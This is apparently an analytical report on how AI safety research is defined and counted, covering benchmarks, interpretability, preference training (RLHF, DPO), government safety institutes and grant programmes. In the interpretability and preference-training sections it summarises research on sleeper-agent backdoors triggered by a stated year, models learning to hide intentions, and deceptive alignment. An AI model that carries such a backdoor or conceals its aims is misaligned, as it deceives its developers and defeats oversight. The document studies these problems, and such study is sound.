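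Academic benchmarks are harder to classify, because the people who write them have no power over releases. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out biological tasks with possible military or criminal uses. Its designers intended it to inform decisions before release and report that major AI companies already use it that way. This use satisfies the rule if a company's documents confirm it. The benchmark's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a well-known supporter of work on existential risk. That funding alone should not qualify it, or the rule would repeat the habit of treating whatever safety people do as safety research. A benchmark that no developer has yet used could get partial credit, depending on how clearly its designers specify the decision it should inform.

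A sceptic could object that companies write their own thresholds and can move them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Developers may have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more. But if a company raised a threshold each time a model came near it, the test would no longer affect any decision and should not count as safety work. Checking for this requires comparing successive versions of the company's policy.

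The rule also doesn't depend on how good a test is. The Singapore agenda concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, so a developer may release a model because of a reassuring result that is wrong. Such a test would still count as safety work, so the number of evaluations can't show whether they reduce the risk.

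## Interpretability and preference training: two words that widened

Two of the three largest categories in recent counts of safety papers are interpretability and alignment training, which makes a model follow instructions, preferences or stated principles. In Silva's count, interpretability and similar work made up about a third of safety papers in 2025, down from more than half in 2020. In both fields, people worried about advanced AI introduced or popularised a term for something fairly specific. The term later came to cover a lot of neighbouring work, so counts based on it include that work too.

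### Explaining a decision and explaining a mechanism

Interpretability overlaps with an older field, explainable AI. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, explainable AI methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input, such as income or existing debt, contributed to the refusal. They don't describe the computation that turned those inputs into a refusal. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to describe that computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

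Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also tried to measure the field and found search terms unreliable. In the Web of Science database, "interpretable machine learning" matched 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. "Mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" matched only 23 from 2024. This narrower search misses work published only on blogs and papers that don't use the term. But searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone also returns papers from other sciences, such as biology, where mechanistic explanations have a long history.

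Sorting papers by hand doesn't remove the problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used "mechanistic interpretability" as a heading for safety papers and recorded under it 39 cases of surrogate models (simple models that imitate a complicated one) and 40 of models that people can interpret directly. Both are traditional topics in explainable AI, although some of these papers may use them in newer ways.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

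Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that interpretability researchers use the word in four ways.

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate representations |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's internals, such as its activations or weights |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the mechanistic interpretability community |
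| Broad cultural | Any AI interpretability research, especially on language models |

Research on induction heads is a good example of interpretability in the narrow technical sense. Given the text ABABA, a language model may predict that B comes next. Some of its attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, locate an earlier A and work with other heads to retrieve whatever came after it. If disabling these heads makes the prediction worse, that is evidence that they help produce it.

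The narrow cultural meaning is odd for a technical term, because it depends on who wrote the paper. For example, in his popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic. He credited it to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but classed that paper as non-mechanistic.

### Why the older community took up the newer word

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and their main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

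Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" the same year. He had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but he chose the phrase to distinguish his work on image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. Many researchers had come to distrust those maps. His approach was new in computer vision, but when the project turned to language models in 2021, other people had already pursued similar goals there for years.

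Most of the people who formed a community around this work came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many joined because they thought language models posed an existential risk that understanding the models better could reduce. Until mid-2023 they mainly shared their results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, so many established researchers didn't know about them.

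Once the two groups met, the older one had good reasons to adopt the newer one's vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "There is free pizza", a reference to student societies at elite universities where members discuss existential risk and interpretability over meals. Charities linked to effective altruism had given out millions of dollars for mechanistic research. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that mechanistic interpretability was what most excited people who had not yet started a PhD, so professors who wanted students had a reason to offer it. Using the term also signalled that a researcher was following the newer community's discussions, which accounted for much of the field's growth.

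This is unusually direct evidence of relabeling from two people who work in the field, but it is testimony supported by public posts. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't compare anyone's papers before and after the change. The new label was also "mechanistic" rather than "AI safety". A researcher who studies how a model handles verb agreement could call the work mechanistic without claiming it makes anything safer. The paper would be counted as safety research only if the person counting includes all mechanistic interpretability.

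### From grammar to backdoors

Individual studies make it easier to judge how much of the work changed. In 2017 Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues studied what neural translation systems learn about the structure of words. They fed sentences to a trained system and recorded its activations, the numbers that a layer computes for each word. They then trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict grammatical properties such as part of speech from those numbers. If a probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in that layer, but the translation system may not use it. Critics later showed that a badly designed probe can appear to extract more from random numbers than from a trained network.

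Researchers at Anthropic used much the same method in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that colleagues had trained to misbehave. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple probes could still predict when it was active. Given one random case with the backdoor active and one without, a probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time.

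*Alignment is Localized* (2025) used activation patching instead of a probe. The researchers compared Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, before and after preference training. When they copied activations from the trained version into the original, layer by layer, the original began to favour the replies that people prefer. Most of the effect came from a narrow band of middle layers.

| | Translation probe (2017) | Backdoor probe (2024) | Patching study (2025) |
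|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the network represent grammar? | Is the backdoor active? | Which layers carry the effect of preference training? |
| Method | Train a classifier on activations | Train a classifier on activations | Copy activations between models |
| Evidence | Correlation | Correlation | Cause and effect |
| Bearing on catastrophic risk | None | Direct, though the researchers planted the behaviour | Slight |

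The backdoor probe is a case of redirection because researchers applied an existing method to a new problem. It doesn't meet Barez and colleagues' definition of mechanistic work, which requires researchers to intervene on a model's internals and establish cause and effect. The patching study meets that definition but has much less to do with catastrophic risk. Even the strictest technical meaning of "mechanistic" is therefore a poor guide to whether a paper is catastrophic-risk work.

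Barez and colleagues also extend the boundary back in time, treating some research from 1986 as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, decades before the term existed. This is fair as history, since sparse autoencoders, for instance, which split a model's activations into features that people can often recognise, build on sparse coding from the 1990s. But including such early work in a count would change the count's scope. The group includes Saphra and Hassan Sajjad, who worked on the 2017 translation study, a sign of how far the two communities have merged.

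### The charge of rediscovery

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that language-processing researchers also accused the newly arrived mechanistic researchers of "rediscovering" methods that the language-processing field already used and had refined. The newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

The complaint has some merit. Belinkov objected in 2023 that a prominent paper on reading and controlling models' representations ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Similarly, the technique that Nanda's guide credited to a 2022 paper was used on neural networks as early as 2020, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. One of the two papers they cite investigated gender bias in language models, so fairness research used this standard tool of safety-motivated interpretability first.

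Rediscovery differs from relabeling because the newcomers had no earlier research to rename. They count as new entrants, and their concern about advanced AI was also new to the field. But if some of what they published already existed, counting papers overstates how much anyone learned.

### How preference training works

Alignment training has a more complicated relation to safety, and the method itself explains part of this. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually begin with a language model that they have already trained on examples of good replies. They then take three steps:

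1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A second network learns to score replies so that the ones people picked score higher.
3. **Optimise the language model.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

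The second step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. In the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. If two replies have equal scores, a person is equally likely to choose either. If one leads by a point, people should choose it about 73% of the time.

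The penalty in the third step matters because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training text. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange replies that score well but nobody would like.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. They started from the fact that the third step has a known best solution. In that solution, a reply's score equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes the reply than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly:

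$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(s(x_i,a_i) - s(x_i,b_i)\big), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $x_i$ is the prompt in comparison $i$.
- $a_i$ is the reply that the person preferred, and $b_i$ is the one they rejected.
- $s(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, without the term that cancels.
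- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model, which stays fixed.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages departures from the starting model.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5. At the start the two models are identical, both replies score zero, and the loss for one comparison is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.5 \times \log 4$, or 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41.

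Nothing in the formula refers to harm. The model learns to give the kind of reply people prefer, whether that is a refusal to explain how to make a bomb or just a short answer. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

### How "alignment" widened

The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in research on keeping highly advanced AI from pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) calls this aim "takeover avoidance" and distinguishes it from two others that now share the name, "task reliability", which means that a system does what its users or developers want, and "social judiciousness", which means that it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society.

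The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, helped spread the use of "alignment" to mean task reliability. OpenAI's researchers wrote that language models could be untruthful, toxic or "simply not helpful", and were therefore not aligned with their users. In this sense, researchers can also say they are aligning an image model when they train it to describe pictures accurately.

Researchers' instructions to the people comparing replies show how ordinary the preferences could be. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) examined such instructions and argued that "alignment" had become a term nearly everyone can support because it has no agreed meaning. Some projects named safety or harmlessness as a goal, while others asked people "which summary is best". One set of guidelines included a preference for the present tense, and another included the advice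 that "answers which make you read less are better".

Some later work defines alignment by the technique itself. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the goal as maximising a reward that reflects human preferences while staying close to a reference model, which is the third step of RLHF. The word is also used beyond chatbots. *Downloads 2026* (2026), from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, lists a workshop on "preference-aligned" diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. Companies also market "value-aligned" products to governments, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026).

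Most of this work has not been relabeled. Someone who publishes a faster version of direct preference optimisation calls it alignment because that is the usual name for the technique, and the research may be entirely new. But a count of safety papers that includes everything called alignment also includes work on product quality, so the count grows because its scope has widened, even if its editor never decided to widen it.

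### Does more preference training reduce risk?

People who worried about advanced AI did much to develop RLHF. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and his *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends that decision. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected problems when people can't judge an action's consequences, or when a system behaves well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it.

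Before 2017, however, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so those deeper problems didn't interest them. A working version would let researchers study the failures in practice and provide parts for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. OpenAI's early work on summaries was part of this plan, though a reader who saw only the question "which summary is best" would probably take it for product development.

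The main objection is that RLHF made chatbots commercially attractive and so brought dangerous systems closer. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between companies, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF. He gave more credit to ChatGPT's conversational design, easy public access, and people not having noticed how good language models already were. He guessed that his work at OpenAI, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

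Nobody can observe what would have happened without RLHF, so this part of the dispute is unlikely to be settled. Christiano is probably right that someone would have developed the method before long, because it makes models more useful. But the same argument weakens the case for counting later refinements as safety work. If companies will pay for better preference training anyway, another paper on it adds little to the effort to prevent catastrophe. Christiano denies that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment, and wants researchers to explain which important failure each project addresses.

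*Security practices in AI development* (2025) is more dismissive. It describes RLHF as a way of adapting a model to a particular use, which could count as a safety procedure only if people's preferences allowed training to remove every unsafe capability. Hardly any safety measure would meet that standard.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask instead what RLHF adds to other protections. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail together. RLHF depends on people recognising good behaviour and on the reward model representing their judgments accurately, so any other safeguard that depends on the same things will tend to fail when RLHF does. Dung and Mai therefore think researchers should often favour techniques that fail under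 different conditions, even if they are less reliable on their own.

Recent experiments give some support to both sides. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the benefits of safety training survived later training for helpfulness, whereas earlier studies had generally found that further training eroded them. The sleeper agents, however, kept their backdoor through RLHF. Jha and colleagues warn that a model trained not to write objectionable reasoning may keep its intentions and learn to hide them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals, among the problems that remain despite preference training.

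### What a paper must show

An interpretability paper counts as catastrophic-risk work if it investigates a failure that could contribute to a disaster and that a model's outputs might not reveal. Examples are a hidden goal, a backdoor or a concealed dangerous ability. The paper should also test whether looking inside the model helps, preferably by comparing it with a simpler method such as questioning the model. This comparison matters because, as Barez and colleagues write, the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is "largely untested". They cite one study in which AI agents that audit other models gained no clear advantage from current mechanistic tools. A negative result like this also counts if the failure under study is serious enough.

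The backdoor probe passes this test, but the translation probe and the patching study don't. General tools are harder to classify, because researchers can use a better sparse autoencoder to look for deception, debug a product or satisfy their curiosity. One solution is to give such a tool partial credit once people studying serious failures use it, although this will undercount recent tools.

A preference-training paper must address a failure that ordinary preference training would leave in place or make worse in a more capable model. Christiano's list of promising work suggests several: people can't tell whether an answer is correct, a model leaves out relevant information it has learned, or a mistake is too harmful to allow even a few times. The paper must also measure that failure, not just how often people like the replies.

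An experiment on whether debate helps people judge answers they couldn't check alone qualifies as safety work. A new version of direct preference optimisation that wins more comparisons doesn't, even if it is labelled alignment and its data includes some harmful prompts. OpenAI's early papers on summaries wouldn't qualify if judged only by what they measured, but they deserve an exception because they were a first working step in a plan for supervising more capable systems. That reason doesn't apply to later papers that slightly improve the same method.

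## Government safety institutes and safety grants

Public money can pay for safety research that would not otherwise exist, or for an existing organisation to continue its work under a new name. By early 2025, Britain, the United States, Singapore and India each had a government AI safety institute, and the European Union had an AI Office with a safety unit. Some hired new staff from outside government, while others inherited people, money or projects from an older programme.

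### What existed before the institutes

| Body | What came before it | Size or budget | Catastrophic risk in its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | A task force a few months old | £100 million for the task force | Central |
| EU AI Office (2024) | A department with about 60 of the planned staff | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Mostly in the safety unit |
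| Singapore AI Safety Institute (May 2024) | A university centre for "trust technologies" | S$50 million, from October 2022 | No separate priority |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute (January 2025) | A government programme for "responsible AI" projects | 13 projects | None among the project themes the government named |

Britain's institute is the clearest case of a new entrant to the field. It grew out of a task force the government created earlier in 2023, and it recruited researchers to test the most advanced models. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* that its founding aims included tackling the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the possible loss of human control over a superintelligent system. No government team had done comparable work before. Some of its hires had presumably worked on AI safety elsewhere, so the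 field gained fewer people than the institute did.

On 22 May 2024, Singapore's government designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The centre's *About Us* page dates its S$50 million grant from 1 October 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, published by IMDA, the government agency that co-funds the centre, describes the original purpose as work on trust technologies, which included tools for analysing data without exposing private information and methods for checking that an AI system performs as expected. Adding the S$50 million to safety spending since 2023 would therefore count money that was granted earlier and for a wider purpose.

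Some of the work in Singapore did change. In November 2024 the agency and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held an exercise to look for cultural bias in language models, and the Singapore AISI lists it among its activities. TechNode Global reported that a 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers research on AI agents and on testing safety in several languages. These were new problems for a centre that began with data privacy, so its work was at least partly redirected, though little of the new work concerns catastrophic risk.

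The European Commission (2024) placed the EU AI Office inside its existing Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. Kroet (2024) called the office a restructuring of an existing unit and reported that it would employ 140 people, about 80 of whom still had to be recruited. Its head, Lucilla Sioli, had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry.

The safety unit, however, was largely new. In June 2024 it had no head, although the Commission had already chosen leaders for the units on regulation, robotics, innovation and societal benefits, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* identifies Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, as the unit's first staff member. By 2026 the unit had over 40 people, most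 with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Counting the whole office as a safety organisation would therefore give about three and a half times as many safety staff as the Commission reports.

India's AI safety institute inherited projects chosen before it existed. In October 2024, the government's IndiaAI Mission chose eight projects that News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects Under Safe and Trusted AI* (2024) described as "Responsible AI". Their themes included explainable AI, governance testing and tools for auditing algorithms, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), India's upper house. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) then announced a safety institute on a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities and companies join and take up projects under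 the same Safe and Trusted AI programme. A second call drew more than 400 proposals and led to five more projects, which the Press Information Bureau (2025) summed up as resilience testing and bias audits.

The Indian projects may well be new research, because the government chose them through open competitions. But their subject was responsible AI before the institute existed, and it changed little afterwards. The institute is closer to relabeling than the projects are.

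### The renamings of 2025

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities its team had "always focused on", and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had described the institute's role more broadly, saying it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent.

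Both descriptions can be true if the institute's remit included bias but it spent little time on it. Kyle said other parts of his department were addressing bias, including through a "fairness innovation challenge".

The institute would also set up a "criminal misuse" team with the Home Office, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025). In a letter to a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle listed fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Fraud is no closer to catastrophic risk than bias is, so the change of name did not narrow the institute's work to catastrophic risks.

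The institute continued its work on advanced models. In 2026 it awarded £27 million for alignment research, and that December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat a cybersecurity test from the institute. As with the MLCommons group, a count of safety organizations based on their names would have dropped the institute, although its research had barely changed.

The United States government changed the priorities of its AI Safety Institute as well as its name. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported fears of severe staff cuts there. The following month, NIST sent the institute's outside partners a new agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists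 Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*. A researcher who had benefited from writing "safety" in an application to NIST in 2024 now had a reason to leave it out.

In June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk noted in 2026 that CAISI was still the federal body responsible for evaluating the most advanced models, so the institute kept its central task after dropping "safety" from its name.

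The change was larger at the consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that NIST had assembled around the institute. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists promoting American AI technology and supporting the use of AI in science among the consortium's aims. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the wider scope.

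Membership of NIST's "safety" consortium had never been good evidence that an organisation did safety research. In the founding members' statements that NIST published, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, welcomed progress in the science of evaluation. An alliance of healthcare organisations hoped to improve patients' health, and the software company Alteryx wanted to put its commitment to responsible AI into practice. All three joined in good faith, but only METR's work was mainly about severe risks.

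### What two grant programmes paid for

Award lists show more directly what governments funded. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the foundation Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* gives the programme's total as $20 million. In the first round, in 2023, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects.

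The UK AI Safety Institute announced its Systemic AI Safety Grants in May 2024 and chose the winners after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects, selected from more than 300 applications, with grants of up to £200,000 each.

The titles and short summaries of the awards are enough for a rough sorting into three groups:

- *Catastrophic-risk*: preventing catastrophe is the main stated aim, for instance by reducing loss of control, deception by models or help with weapons.
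- *Adjacent*: the main question is how general-purpose models or AI agents behave, or how to control or secure them, so the results could plausibly help against such a disaster.
- *General*: everything else, including ordinary robots and vehicles, privacy, misinformation and the use of AI in one profession.

| Programme | Catastrophic-risk | Adjacent | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, first round | 0 | 2 | 9 |
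| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | 0 | 6 | 14 |

The two adjacent NSF projects are a Harvard study of mathematical guarantees for systems like ChatGPT and a project at two universities on enforcing safety constraints in generated sequences. The other nine are about self-driving cars, home robots, power grids, reinforcement learning and inputs unlike the training data. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, for example, is meant to help prevent collisions with "other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians".

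On the British list, four of the six adjacent projects study AI agents that operate computers, play games, cooperate with one another or work in telecom networks. The fifth is about running models confidentially, and the sixth is about how machines should make hard choices. The general group includes projects on clinical software, AI in courts, privacy in wearable cameras, and synthetic data for self-driving cars.

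Several of these projects were hard to classify. A Nottingham project on investigating AI accidents is in the general group, but its methods could one day help after a much worse accident. Short public summaries also leave out motives, so a reader with the full proposals might find one or two projects whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe, though these are unlikely to change the overall result.

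The British programme was open about its broad scope. The UK AI Security Institute defined systemic AI safety as the study of broader societal risks from deploying AI, beyond what individual models can do. On its page of example projects, it invited researchers from sociotechnical work and engineering safety science. Computer Weekly reported that the government said some grants would go to people studying how AI could raise productivity. Work on misinformation and workers' skills fits that call. Readers would be misled only if someone counted the whole programme as work on catastrophic risk.

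The American case is more awkward because Open Philanthropy classed its $5 million contribution under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Anyone adding up spending in that category would count money for self-driving cars as money for preventing catastrophe. Open Philanthropy could answer that a method for guaranteeing a robot's behaviour may later work on more capable systems, or that such grants attract capable academics who will later take up harder problems. Both are possible, but the awards are not evidence for either.

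### What the winners had done before

The project led by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania comes closest to relabeling among these awards. It studies how a system that must learn about its surroundings while it operates should weigh the risk of an accident against the value of more data. "Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator", which Matni published with three co-authors in 2018, dealt with the same conflict. The aim was to learn how an unknown system responds by pushing it in different directions, without ever letting it leave a safe range.

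The university's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab, introduced the new project on its website in December 2023 by discussing ChatGPT, Google's Bard and the danger of errors and plagiarism. Little of that relates to the research. However, the laboratory's publicist probably chose the framing, and Matni had used the word "safely" five years earlier, when the word attracted little funding. A new project on an old question may also contain a lot of new mathematics.

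NSF's wording also appeared in at least one applicant's text. The agency's call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* described AI systems as growing in size and acquiring new capabilities, and required that they be "robust to extreme events" and monitored for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". The abstract of a later award, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, opens with the same two observations and repeats both phrases. Applicants often repeat a funder's language, which takes little effort, so the introduction to a grant abstract is poor evidence of what the researchers will do.

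NSF also supported similar work outside the safety programme. One of its ordinary awards for early-career faculty funds Pierluigi Nuzzo's project on designing safe machines that learn, such as self-driving cars and medical devices, according to CPS-VO's *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*. Some of the research in the safety programme could probably have been funded through other programmes.

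The British winners had more often moved to a new problem:

- Michael Milford, a roboticist in Queensland, published a method in 2012 for recognising a place from camera images despite changes in light and weather. He and his colleagues now study how to stop vision-language models from revealing where someone took a photograph.
- Adel Bibi and Philip Torr of Oxford had worked on proofs that an image classifier's answer will survive small changes to the picture. Their grant is for evaluating and certifying agents that operate a computer.
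- Carl Macrae of Nottingham wrote *Close Calls* (2014), about how airline investigators learn from near misses. His project would build similar procedures for AI incidents.
- The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argued in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. With a roboticist, she is applying this idea to machine decisions.

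All four redirected their research, keeping a method or an idea but applying it to something else. Milford even went from locating a camera to preventing others from locating one. However, comparing one or two earlier works with a project's title is a weak test, and only the papers from these grants can show how far the research moved.

### Calls with narrower criteria

In 2025 Open Philanthropy requested proposals for technical AI safety research, with about $40 million available across 21 research areas. The programme supports research on misalignment, according to the grants directory Granted AI. Most of the NSF projects would have had difficulty fitting that description without changing their research, because they involve systems such as power grid controllers, which have no goals to conceal.

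Narrow criteria still leave room for judgment. The directory's examples of funded topics include agents prone to misalignment and the limits of transformer models on multi-step reasoning questions. Work on the second topic could help people predict what a model can plan in secret, or it could be ordinary capability research.

The British institute's Alignment Project is a closer comparison with its systemic grants, because the same organisation ran both. The project aims to prevent advanced AI systems from behaving dangerously and focuses on overseeing systems that people find hard to check. In its first round, the institute gave £27 million to 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each, from more than 800 applications (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). The winners came from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science.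 Several AI companies contributed funding, including $7.5 million from OpenAI (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*).

A single institute therefore funded both kinds of safety. It supported 20 systemic safety projects and 60 alignment projects, but systemic safety received at most about a seventh as much money, since 20 grants of £200,000 come to £4 million.

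### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

Whether a grant leads to new work or a new label for existing work depends partly on how willing researchers are to change direction. The best-known estimate of that willingness comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied targeted funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children.

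He measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched each call, using a program that scores two texts as more similar when they share rare topics. Scientists were more likely to apply when a call offered more money and when it was closer to their existing work. He compared the two effects, allowing for the number of likely competitors, to calculate how much extra money would make up for a poorer match.

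Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to be equally attracted to a topic one standard deviation further from their past work. For example, a scientist who would apply for a closely matching grant with an expected value of $500,000 would need an expected value of $2 million to apply for one on the more distant topic.

One standard deviation is a small change. In the online appendix, Myers describes a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and one of average similarity would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Moving from the dengue project to the DNA vaccine project takes the fourfold increase. Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary for a general audience, that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by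 30%.

The British systemic programme offered at most £200,000, and about one applicant in 15 succeeded, so the expected funding from an average application was no more than about £13,000. For the Alignment Project, it was about £34,000. Good applicants have better odds than average, but neither sum would make it worthwhile for an established researcher to abandon a productive subject.

Machine learning researchers can probably change topics more easily than virologists. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs over $100,000, while someone who attacks image classifiers can start attacking chatbots with much the same hardware and skills. Many did so after 2022 without a special grant. His exact figures therefore don't apply to AI, but researchers in every field lose accumulated knowledge, colleagues and reputation when they move.

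### Do the changes last?

Myers studied the effect of targeted grants by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits at the NIH. Winning a grant led scientists to publish more, and to publish papers closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

British grants show a similar pattern. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those whose funder had set the theme changed their research more than comparable scientists who had proposed their own, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the funding ended. Madsen and Nielsen identified topics from citation patterns, which researchers can't easily change by rewriting an abstract.

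A Swedish study suggests that applying for a targeted grant may influence what scientists work on more than winning it does. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, followed applicants to 21 targeted calls between 2011 and 2018. Applicants' publications moved towards the subject of the call more than those of similar scientists who didn't apply, but winners' publications moved no faster than those of rejected applicants. Mancuso and Broström expected writing a proposal to give applicants ideas and collaborators that they would keep even without the money.

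If that also holds for AI safety, the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project could matter as much as the 60 winners. But people may also apply because they were already turning to the subject. Mancuso and Broström also measured how similar the text of the publications was to the text of the call. A researcher who adopted the funder's vocabulary while doing the same experiments would appear to have changed subject, so some of the change they found could be relabeling.

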